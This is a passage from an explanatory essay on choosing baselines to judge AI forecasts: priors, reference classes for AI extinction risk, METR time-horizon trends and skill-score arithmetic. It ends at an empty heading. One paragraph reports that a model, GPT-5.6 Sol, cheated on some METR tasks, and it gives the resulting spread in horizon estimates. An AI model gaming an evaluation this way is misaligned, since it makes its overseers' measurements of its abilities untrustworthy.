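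A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the model, objects that there is no clear-cut "first trial" of AGI, so it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson has an answer, which is to drop the trials and treat the model as a set of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will take. On this reading, "1 in 300" is shorthand for an even chance of success within 299 years of work, which is a meaningful belief even if people disagree with it.

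Another worry is that the method would give a sizeable probability to anything people have tried to do, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that such cases call for different inputs: an earlier start, a lower chance of success in the first year, and more weight on the goal being impossible. This avoids the absurd results but shows how much the method depends on the judgment of whoever chooses the inputs. Davidson acknowledges that the choices are highly subjective, and he sometimes adjusted them after considering whether the resulting probability of AGI seemed reasonable.

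This last problem is the most serious for a baseline, because a semi-informative prior already contains a good deal of human judgment. An expert who fails to beat it may have scored worse than another expert. An evaluator can reduce this problem by using inputs published before the forecasts were made.

The method also leaves out most of the evidence about AI. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. But AI systems improved greatly in the five years to the end of 2025, which is a reason to raise the estimate. A baseline can legitimately leave out such evidence, and doing so makes it easier to see what forecasters add. However, a forecaster could then beat this baseline just by following the news.

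Davidson did not test the method on past technologies, but suggested collecting the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how well the method would have predicted them. Sempere (2023) proposed asking experts to build semi-informative priors for events that will resolve within a few years. Sempere also used Laplace's rule to predict how many mathematical conjectures would be resolved in three, five and ten years, and promised to become more sceptical of the rule if the actual number fell outside its 99% range.

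### Which past cases resemble AI

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that we cannot use any reference class to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that even ordinary risks have no single correct class, but think the problem is worse for some risks than for others. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. For car accidents, estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Geopolitical events are harder. When Greece seemed likely to leave the eurozone, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. Extinction from AI resembles past events even less. They say that past animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents provide no information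 about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

They contrast AI with asteroids. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains that with enough data of this kind, people who start with very different assumptions end up with nearly the same estimate. The table of first-year chances above shows the same effect with a record of 10,000 years. For AI, the relevant record is so short that people can keep whatever estimate they started with.

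In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) argues for using reference classes anyway. Many arguments that AI is dangerous are claims about intelligence in general, such as that intelligent agents tend to acquire resources. If these claims are true, they should also apply to intelligent animals, so we can test them against the history of other species. Freitas-Groff collected several classes and estimated the chance of extinction that each implies over the first fifty years of superhuman AGI.

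| Reference class | Weighted average | Lowest and highest estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Species that faced a newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | Nearly 0 to 58.5% |
| Harm from existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

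Each class has a weakness. Asteroids don't pursue goals, and a faulty car is not much like a misaligned AI system. The figure for inventions depends heavily on a prior similar to Laplace's, because no invention has caused human extinction. For species, the result depends on how widely we define the class. About half of all species of large animals went extinct after humans arrived, and no other primate has caused such extinctions. Freitas-Groff therefore gets a rate of 50% if the class contains only humans, 6.25% if it contains the eight species of great ape, and 0.11% if it contains all 450 or so primates.

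Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it and the discussion returns to intuition. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or low estimate. Someone who expects AI to treat humans as humans treated mammoths should be much more worried than someone who compares AI with earlier inventions. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities because they make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately.

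Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing against any single base rate for AI extinction. It is less damaging to base rates as a standard of comparison, because a baseline doesn't have to be correct. But for estimates that nobody can score yet, base rates can do little more than show whether an estimate is unusual compared with simple counting, and for AI extinction the answer depends on the assumptions. Freitas-Groff's overall averages are 0.03% and 4%, and the XPT medians for extinction by 2100 (0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts) fall between them. However, those averages assume that superhuman AGI arrives. Multiplying them by Davidson's 20% chance of AGI by 2100 gives roughly 0.006% to 0.8%, which includes the superforecasters' median but not the experts'. Someone who thinks AGI is nearly certain this century would have no reason to make that adjustment.

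Evaluators should therefore report a range of base rates. Averaging them into one number hides the disagreement and adds another arbitrary choice, which is the type of mean. The 0.03% and the 4% come from the same classes with the same weights, but the first is a geometric mean and the second an arithmetic mean. Evaluators should choose a few classes before seeing the forecasts, including at least one that people worried about AI would accept and one that sceptics would accept, and publish the starting date, the count and the conversion for each. When the questions resolve, they can compare the forecasters with every base rate in the range. If the forecasters beat only some of them, the evaluators should report which ones.

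## Extrapolating the trend

When a quantity grows every year, its baseline should grow too. Trend extrapolation continues the past rate of change by a fixed rule, such as "the price falls 10% a year". The rule gives a single number for each future date, so to get probabilities the evaluator must also estimate how far the actual value is likely to be from that number. The evaluator therefore has to choose a scale for the trend, a stretch of past data to fit it to (the fitting window) and a model of the errors.

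### Choosing a scale

The costs of many technologies fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. Such a decline is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so evaluators usually take the logarithm of a cost before fitting the trend. The same method works for quantities that double at regular intervals.

A logarithmic scale doesn't suit benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%. An evaluator can instead use the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of questions the AI answers correctly. If a score rose from 10% to 20% in the past year, the choice of scale makes a large difference to the forecast.

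| Scale | After one more year | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Logarithm | 40% | 80% | 160% |
| Log-odds | 36% | 56% | 74% |

On the log-odds scale, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, which roughly doubles low scores. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says his benchmark forecasts were too low partly because he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

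### The random walk with drift

A common error model is the random walk with drift. At each step, the quantity changes by a constant amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the quantity on the chosen scale, and the shocks have mean zero and standard deviation s. The evaluator estimates the drift as the average change per step over the last m steps, which is the latest value minus the value m steps earlier, divided by m. The forecast for t steps ahead is the latest value plus t times the estimated drift.

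Part of the error in this forecast comes from new shocks, whose total variance after t steps is s²t. The rest comes from the drift. An estimate from m noisy steps has variance s²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in it by t, which adds s²t²/m. Together,

error variance = s²(t + t²/m)

Over long periods, most of the forecast variance comes from error in the estimated drift. If the drift is estimated from five past steps, future shocks and drift error contribute equally to the variance of a forecast five steps ahead. At 20 steps ahead, the shocks contribute 20s² and the drift error 80s², where s² is the variance of the shock in one step. Fitting the drift to 16 past steps would reduce the total from 100s² to 45s².

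To find the chance that the quantity will exceed some threshold, the evaluator divides the gap between the threshold and the forecast by the square root of the variance, then looks up the result in a table of the normal distribution. This treats s as known, but Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimate s from the same m steps and use Student's t distribution, which gives more probability to large errors. The expected squared error is then (m − 1)/(m − 3) times as large. It doubles with five past steps, triples with four, and is infinite with three.

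### Tests on past technologies

Researchers test trend rules by hindcasting. They pick a past date, fit the rule to data from before it, and compare the rule's forecasts with what happened next.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well six rules forecast the costs of 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data each. The rules included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are nearly equivalent in practice because production tends to grow exponentially.

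Nagy and colleagues measured error as the absolute difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual cost. The square root of this error grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. The error varied about ten times more between technologies than between rules, so the choice of rule for a baseline may matter less than how predictable the technology is. There is good reason to keep a baseline simple, because one rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

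A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction. An evaluator therefore gains little by adding Wright's law as a second baseline, and would also need a forecast of future production to use it.

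Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk with drift on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted because a shock in one year tended to be followed by another in the same direction. Applying the same correction for this to every technology brought the formula into line with the errors, though Farmer and Lafond chose the correction's size to fit those same errors. Forecasts improved as the fitting window grew from 4 years to 16. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend, but few series were long enough to check this.

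Farmer and Lafond also used the method to forecast the price of solar panels, which had been falling by about 10% a year. Using 33 years of data, they estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) applied similar methods to the cost of replacing fossil fuels.

These results probably make trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting near the start of those records could not have known which ones to remove. Farmer and Lafond report that leaving out various other data made little difference, but their test covers only technologies whose costs turned out to fall significantly.

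How a rule uses the latest data point also matters. The random walk starts from the latest value. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a line to all the past data and extended it. Recent solar electricity prices had been above that line, so their forecast dropped sharply in the first year. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value was more accurate on average, especially over short periods. But if that value is measured wrongly, the whole forecast shifts.

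### Two trends in AI time horizons

One of the best-known trends in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each AI model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

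The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. In its eighth wave, the institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would achieve by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest published horizon was 1.5 hours and the year had about 8.4 months left. If the horizon doubles every d months, the forecast is

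1.5 × 2^(8.4/d) hours

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Hours | Doubling time it implies |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 | None |
| Public (median) | 3.0 | 8.4 months |
| Experts (median) | 3.4 | 7.1 months |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 | 7 months |
| Superforecasters (median) | 3.5 | 6.9 months |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 | 4 months |

An evaluator could have defended either doubling time in April. Seven months was METR's original estimate, from data going back to 2019. When METR (2026) announced a larger set of tasks in January, it put the doubling time over the full period at 196 days, which gives 3.7 hours. But recent progress had been faster. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 210 days for the historical trend, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, the last of which gives 5.6 hours. Newsroom America's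 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time on METR's earlier chart. Most of these estimates are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

The experts' median therefore matches the seven-month trend and is only about half of the four-month trend's forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 3.4 and 6.4 hours is 4.7 hours. If the record at the end of the year is higher than that, the four-month trend will have been closer than the experts, and if it is lower, the experts will have been closer. In either case, the experts will have done almost exactly as well as the seven-month trend. An evaluator free to choose the fitting window could report that the experts matched the baseline or, depending on the outcome, that they beat it or lost to it.

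The faster trend looks better so far. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median for the end of the year. In October, Todd wrote that his forecast of six hours seemed on track. METR published its newest update on November 20, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work week. Doubling every 3.6 months from April gives 7.5 hours, but nobody had that estimate in April, so it would be an unfair baseline for the survey.

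The May result also shows how much the starting value matters. From 3.1 hours on May 8, doubling every seven months gives 6.7 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every four months gives 12 hours. So the slow trend started in May gives a higher forecast than the fast trend started in April. The baseline for each forecaster should use the data available on the day they answered.

### From a trend to a probability

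For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the record will reach six hours by the end of 2026, the evaluator also needs the error model. Six hours is two doublings above 1.5 hours. Suppose each step is four months, which puts the end of the year 2.1 steps after April 20, and the shocks have a standard deviation of half a doubling per step.

An evaluator who fits the trend to the 21 steps since 2019 expects 1.2 doublings by the end of the year. The error variance is 0.25 × (2.1 + 2.1²/21), or about 0.58, which gives a standard deviation of 0.76 doublings. The threshold is 0.8 doublings above the forecast, so the chance of reaching it is about 15%.

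Another evaluator fits the trend to the last four steps and finds a doubling time of four months. This evaluator forecasts 2.1 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.89, so the chance is about 54%. If the true variance is twice as large, as it was for Farmer and Lafond's technologies, the first evaluator's probability becomes 23% and the second's becomes 53%.

Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that the record reaches six hours. If it does, the expert's Brier score is 0.49, which is better than the long-window baseline's 0.72 but worse than the short-window baseline's 0.21. If it doesn't, the expert scores 0.09, which is worse than the long-window baseline's 0.02 but better than the short-window baseline's 0.29.

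With the long window, the model gives a 6% chance that the record will end the year below 1.5 hours, but a record can't fall unless METR revises its measurements. The evaluator can correct this by treating the 6% as the chance of no new record.

### Fixing the baseline in advance

As with a reference class, the evaluator should choose the window and publish the rule before anyone knows the outcome. For a time-horizon question, the evaluator would need to state:

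- the data series, including which version of the task set counts
- the scale and the fitting window
- the starting value and its date
- the error model and the scoring rule
- what happens if METR revises the measure or stops publishing it

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that fixing one statistical mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A question written before the fix could resolve differently depending on whether the evaluator used the original or corrected figures.

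Forecasters can also publish the trend they started from. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the record was then about five hours and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She set her median above the trend, at 24 hours, because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Readers can see how much of the forecast came from the trend and how much from her judgment. By March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

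An evaluator could choose the window by hindcasting, using only data from before the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond's results support using the longest window available. For AI, that would have meant the seven-month trend, which has been the less accurate one in 2026, so a rule chosen in advance can still select a worse window.

If there are good arguments for more than one window, the evaluator can report a result for each, as with a range of base rates, or combine them into one forecast. Giving equal weight to the 15% and the 54% in the example above produces a 34% baseline, which reflects uncertainty about whether the faster pace would last. Todd's early forecasts were similarly often halfway between the slower and faster trends.

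The choice of window matters less for some questions. The same LEAP survey asked when AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. From 1.5 hours in April 2026, the seven-month trend reaches eight hours in September 2027 and the four-month trend in February 2027. All three groups therefore expected much slower progress than either trend. To get from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, the horizon would have to double only about once every three years. Both baselines will have been more accurate than all three medians if AI reaches eight hours in 2027, but less accurate than the experts' median if it takes until 2030.

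### Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

A trend in benchmark scores becomes useless when AI can answer nearly every question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. The log-odds scale doesn't solve this problem, because a rise from 98% to 99% doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does a rise from 50% to 67%. One or two questions can therefore determine the whole trend, and at 100% the log-odds are infinite. It would be safer to ask when the score will first pass 80% or 90%.

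Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but METR can measure them only with tasks that are long enough. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and it later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress even if the horizon doubles every four months.

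The scoring of individual runs can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. According to Metavert, its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates.

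The 80% horizon in the LEAP question is less exposed to this problem because it is much shorter than the 50% horizon, and METR has more tasks of that length. But a question about 2030 would need a task set that doesn't exist yet.

### Changes of pace and short records

The random walk assumes that the drift is constant. Past technologies sometimes broke from their trends, and Farmer and Lafond's error estimates include the effect of those breaks. An evaluator who applies these estimates to AI assumes that its breaks will be about as large and as common as those of past technologies.

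It can also be hard to tell whether a change of pace is real or caused by the scale used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improves steadily would appear to speed up as it passed through the easy range and then slow down, and a doubling time fitted to the fast period would be too short.

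Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The choice of window changes the doubling time much more, with Greenblatt's estimates ranging from 135 to 210 days. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

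Over several decades, the formula gives ranges so wide that they are almost useless. A forecast for 2100 is 222 steps ahead. With the 21 steps of data and the shocks assumed earlier, its standard deviation is about 25 doublings, so an error of one standard deviation would make the predicted time horizon wrong by a factor of tens of millions. A straight line drawn to 2100 does not show this uncertainty.

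### Questions with no series to extend

Catastrophe questions have no trend to extrapolate. The yearly number of human extinctions has always been zero, so continuing that series gives the same forecast as assuming no change.

An evaluator can extend a related series, such as the length of tasks that AI can complete, but such a series doesn't measure the risk directly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work often has neither. This difference doesn't affect forecasts of METR's own measure, but it weakens any argument that uses the trend to predict when dangerous AI will arrive.

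Even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would not resolve most of the disagreement about risk. Suppose a trend gives a 90% chance that AI will reach a dangerous level of capability by 2040. Someone who thinks such AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe gets a risk of 0.9%, and someone who thinks the chance is 20% gets 18%. The evaluator can score capability forecasts against the trend, but the trend provides no baseline for the estimates of 1% and 20%.

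## Computing a skill score

After choosing a baseline, the evaluator scores it on the same questions as the forecasters and combines the two results into a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean score / baseline's mean score)

With the Brier score, perfect forecasts have a skill of 100% and forecasts as accurate as the baseline have a skill of 0%. Forecasts worse than the baseline have negative skill, which has no lower limit.

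The same forecasts can get very different skill scores against different baselines. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting. In 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Against a baseline of always answering 50%, the superforecasters' skill was 68% and GPT-4.5's was 60%. With GPT-4.5 as the baseline, the superforecasters' skill was 20%.

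### Baselines from weather forecasting

The skill score comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists compare a forecast with a standard forecast. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores* explains that the standard forecast usually takes no effort or knowledge to prepare. One example is climatology, the long-run average for the place and date, which is a kind of base rate. Another is persistence, the no-change forecast.

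Allan Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, compared these two with a weighted average of them. Suppose a quantity varies around a stable average with variance σ², and its present value has a correlation of r with its value on the forecast date. The expected squared errors are

- climatology: σ²
- persistence: 2(1 − r)σ²
- a mixture, with weight r on the present value and 1 − r on the average: (1 − r²)σ²

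Persistence beats climatology when r is above 0.5, and the mixture is at least as good as either. If r is 0.5, climatology and persistence both have an error of σ², while the mixture has an error of 0.75σ². A forecaster with an error of 0.8σ² then has a skill of 20% against climatology or persistence but −7% against the mixture.

The mixture suits quantities that return to an average, such as unemployment, but not ones that keep growing, such as AI time horizons.

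### One forecast against three baselines

Suppose an expert gives an event a 3% chance. The expert's Brier score is 0.0009 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9409 if it does.

| Baseline | Skill if the event doesn't happen | Skill if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +99.6% | −276% |
| Base rate of 1% | −800% | +4% |
| No change (0%) | Undefined | +6% |

The skill against no change is undefined when nothing happens because the baseline's score is zero, and the formula divides by it.

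The percentages for the 1% base rate are a poor guide to how far apart the expert's and the baseline's scores are. The −800% is so large only because the baseline's own error was tiny. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's score is only 0.0008 worse than the baseline's. If it happens, the expert's score is 0.0392 better, a difference 49 times as large. An expert who gives 3% to many such events therefore does as well as the baseline overall if one in fifty of them happens.

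### Measuring the gain in bits

The log score leads to a measure that avoids this division. If the forecaster gave probability p to what happened and the baseline gave it probability b, the information gain is

gain = log₂(p/b)

The skill score is measured in bits. A forecaster gains one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability the baseline gave it, and loses one bit by giving it half the baseline's probability.

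| Baseline | Gain of a 3% forecast if the event doesn't happen | Gain if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.96 bits | −4.06 bits |
| Base rate of 1% | −0.03 bits | +1.58 bits |
| No change (0%) | −0.04 bits | Infinite |

The skill of −800% corresponds to a loss of 0.03 bits relative to the baseline. The loss in bits is a better guide to the strength of the evidence, because the expert gave a 97% chance to what happened and the baseline gave it 99%, and one uneventful outcome can hardly distinguish between them.

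Gains can also be added across questions and from one baseline to another. If the event doesn't happen, the 1% base rate gains 0.99 bits over 50%, and the expert loses 0.03 bits to the base rate. The expert therefore gains 0.96 bits over 50%, which comes from knowing that such events are rare.

If events of this kind happen 3% of the time, the expert can expect to gain about 0.019 bits per question over the 1% base rate. That is only about two bits over a hundred questions, so it would take a long record to show that 3% was the better estimate.

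The infinite gain in the table comes from the log score's infinite penalty for forecasting 0% on an event that then happens. The evaluator can avoid this by replacing the zero with a small probability, such as 0.1%, but the replacement value affects the result and the evaluator needs to choose it in advance.

### When hedging raises the skill score

Forecasters can sometimes raise their expected skill score by hedging, which means reporting a probability they don't believe. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this can happen even if the underlying score is proper, because the outcome affects the baseline's score as well as the forecaster's.

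Suppose an expert believes an event has a 3% chance, and an evaluator will calculate the expert's skill on that question alone, using a 1% base rate as the baseline. The expert's expected skill score is −776% for honestly reporting 3% and +97% for falsely reporting 0%.

Forecasters gain less from hedging when there are many questions, since a single outcome then has little effect on the baseline's average error. But the incentive can remain if the evaluator sets the baseline to the frequency of events in that same set of questions. Suppose there are four questions, and a forecaster is sure that one event will happen and two won't, but gives the fourth a 50% chance. The forecaster maximises their expected skill score by reporting 43% for the fourth, because the baseline's error is smaller if that event doesn't happen, and a given error by the forecaster then lowers the score more.

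The Forecasting Research Institute ran into a similar problem with its Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score). Always answering 50% scores 50 on this index, and perfect forecasts score 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds said in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index was strictly proper. A reader pointed out that for a single question it depends only on the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, which rewards extreme answers. This problem fades as the number of questions grows. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and explained why the error didn't affect its rankings.

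An organiser who wants honest forecasts can reward the difference between the two scores instead of their ratio. Forecasters can't change the baseline's score, so they do best on the difference by reporting what they believe. Information gain has the same advantage because it is a difference between two log scores. Hedging is also not a concern if forecasters didn't know anyone would calculate their skill.

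### Averages of ratios

An evaluator with many questions should average the Brier scores across questions before dividing the forecaster's score by the baseline's. Suppose 3 out of 100 events happen, and a forecaster gave each of the 100 a 3% chance. The forecaster's mean Brier score is 0.0291, and a 1% base rate scores 0.0295, so the skill is +1.4%. If the evaluator calculates skill for each question and then averages, the result is −776%.

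The forecaster was exactly right about the frequency, and the huge negative figure comes entirely from the 97 questions on which the baseline's error was close to zero. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when an evaluator averages skill scores across topics or years and the baseline was nearly perfect in one of them.

### Pooling easy and hard questions

Pooling all the questions creates a different problem. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrate it with an imaginary planet with two islands, where nobody can predict the weather beyond each island's long-run pattern. Forecasters predict whether the daily maximum temperature will be above zero. It is usually above zero on one island and below zero on the other.

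Suppose the event happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. A forecaster who gives 84% and 16% every day has a Brier score of 0.134. If the evaluator pools the islands, the base rate is 50%, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster appears to have a skill of 46%. The skill is zero when measured against each island's base rate. As Hamill and Juras moved the islands' average temperatures further apart, the apparent skill rose, although the forecasts contained no more information about any particular day.

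This could easily happen with AI questions. A question set might contain 50 questions about benchmark thresholds, of which AI passes 80%, and 50 about drastic new laws, of which governments pass 5%. A forecaster who answers 80% to every benchmark question and 5% to every question about laws has a skill score of 58% against the pooled frequency of 42.5%. The score reflects real knowledge that AI passes benchmark thresholds more often than governments pass drastic laws, but anyone who knew the two base rates could get the same score.

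Hamill and Juras found a large effect in real forecasts too. They used the equitable threat score, which measures how well yes-or-no forecasts do after allowing for lucky hits, to score 25 winters of U.S. forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they scored six groups of places with similar rainfall separately and averaged the results.

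Pooling also gives more weight to questions with uncertain outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every 5% question perfectly but only predicts the base rate on the others. Another predicts the base rate on the 5% questions but improves the Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets the better pooled score.

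| Forecaster | Skill on rare events | Skill on even-odds events | Pooled skill | Average of the two skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on rare events | 100% | 0% | 16% | 50% |
| Better on even-odds events | 0% | 40% | 34% | 20% |

Which of the two forecasters ranks higher depends on the method. The pooled figure is more misleading for AI risk, because catastrophes are rare and a forecaster who predicted them perfectly would get little credit for it.

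Hamill and Juras suggest calculating skill separately for groups with similar base rates, then averaging if a single number is needed. They warn that small groups give noisy results and that outliers can distort the average. For catastrophes, where the baseline's error may be almost zero, reporting each group separately without an average is safer. Hamill and Juras also suggest redefining the events to be equally common everywhere, for example by asking whether the temperature on each island will exceed that island's own median. This redefinition works for benchmark scores but not for catastrophes.

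### How the mix of questions decides the winner

Even within one group, the share of events that happen can determine whether forecasters beat the no-change forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to every change that happens and a 20% chance to every change that doesn't.

| Share of changes that happen | Forecaster's Brier score | No-change score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.050 | 0.030 | −65% |
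| 6% | 0.059 | 0.060 | +1% |
| 20% | 0.104 | 0.200 | +48% |

The forecaster distinguishes the two kinds of question equally well in every row, but the no-change forecast is harder to beat when the question writer includes a larger share of far-fetched changes. Part of the loss in the top row still comes from the forecaster's failure to judge how rare the changes were, since someone who knew that only 3% of them would happen should have given lower probabilities.

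The way researchers select questions can also favour the 50% baseline. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI models on events in simulated worlds, describes this effect when researchers choose questions so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 20% of the time in general, and a forecaster who knows this answers 20%. Half of the selected events will happen, so the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

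Choosing questions with even odds, which makes a 50% baseline harder to beat, can therefore be unfair to forecasters who don't know the questions were chosen this way. Telling them would solve this problem.

### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses two scores that allow for difficulty in different ways. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula for the baseline score on a yes-or-no question, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

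baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

For a yes/no question, the Metaculus baseline score is 100 times the forecast's information gain over a 50% forecast, in bits. A 3% forecast scores +96 if the event doesn't happen and −406 if it does. For a question with N answers, Metaculus compares the forecast with a baseline that gives each answer a probability of 1/N, then rescales the result so that a perfect forecast still scores 100.

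Like any comparison with 50%, the baseline score is a weak test on rare events. Metaculus also limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. This prevents infinite penalties but is a drawback for questions about catastrophe, because it excludes forecasts as low as the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

The peer score compares the forecaster with everyone else who answered the question:

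peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln GM)

GM is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the others gave to what happened. If one person gives extinction by some date a 3% chance and everyone else gives it 0.38%, that person scores −3 if humanity survives and +207 if it doesn't.

Peer scores reduce the effect of difficulty because a hard question is hard for everyone. But the scores on each question add up to zero, so they can't show whether the group as a whole has any skill. Even if every expert on a panel does worse than a base rate, about half may still have positive peer scores. The same forecast also scores higher when the other forecasters are weaker.

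Metaculus averages both scores over the time a question is open and assigns a score of zero for the time before a person's first forecast. The published scores therefore depend on how early people forecast and how often they update, as well as on their accuracy. An evaluator comparing experts with a baseline should score the two as of the same date.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses a simpler version of the peer score, subtracting the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's. The crowd forecast is the median of the previous 11 forecasts, each from a different person.

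### Adjusting for difficulty

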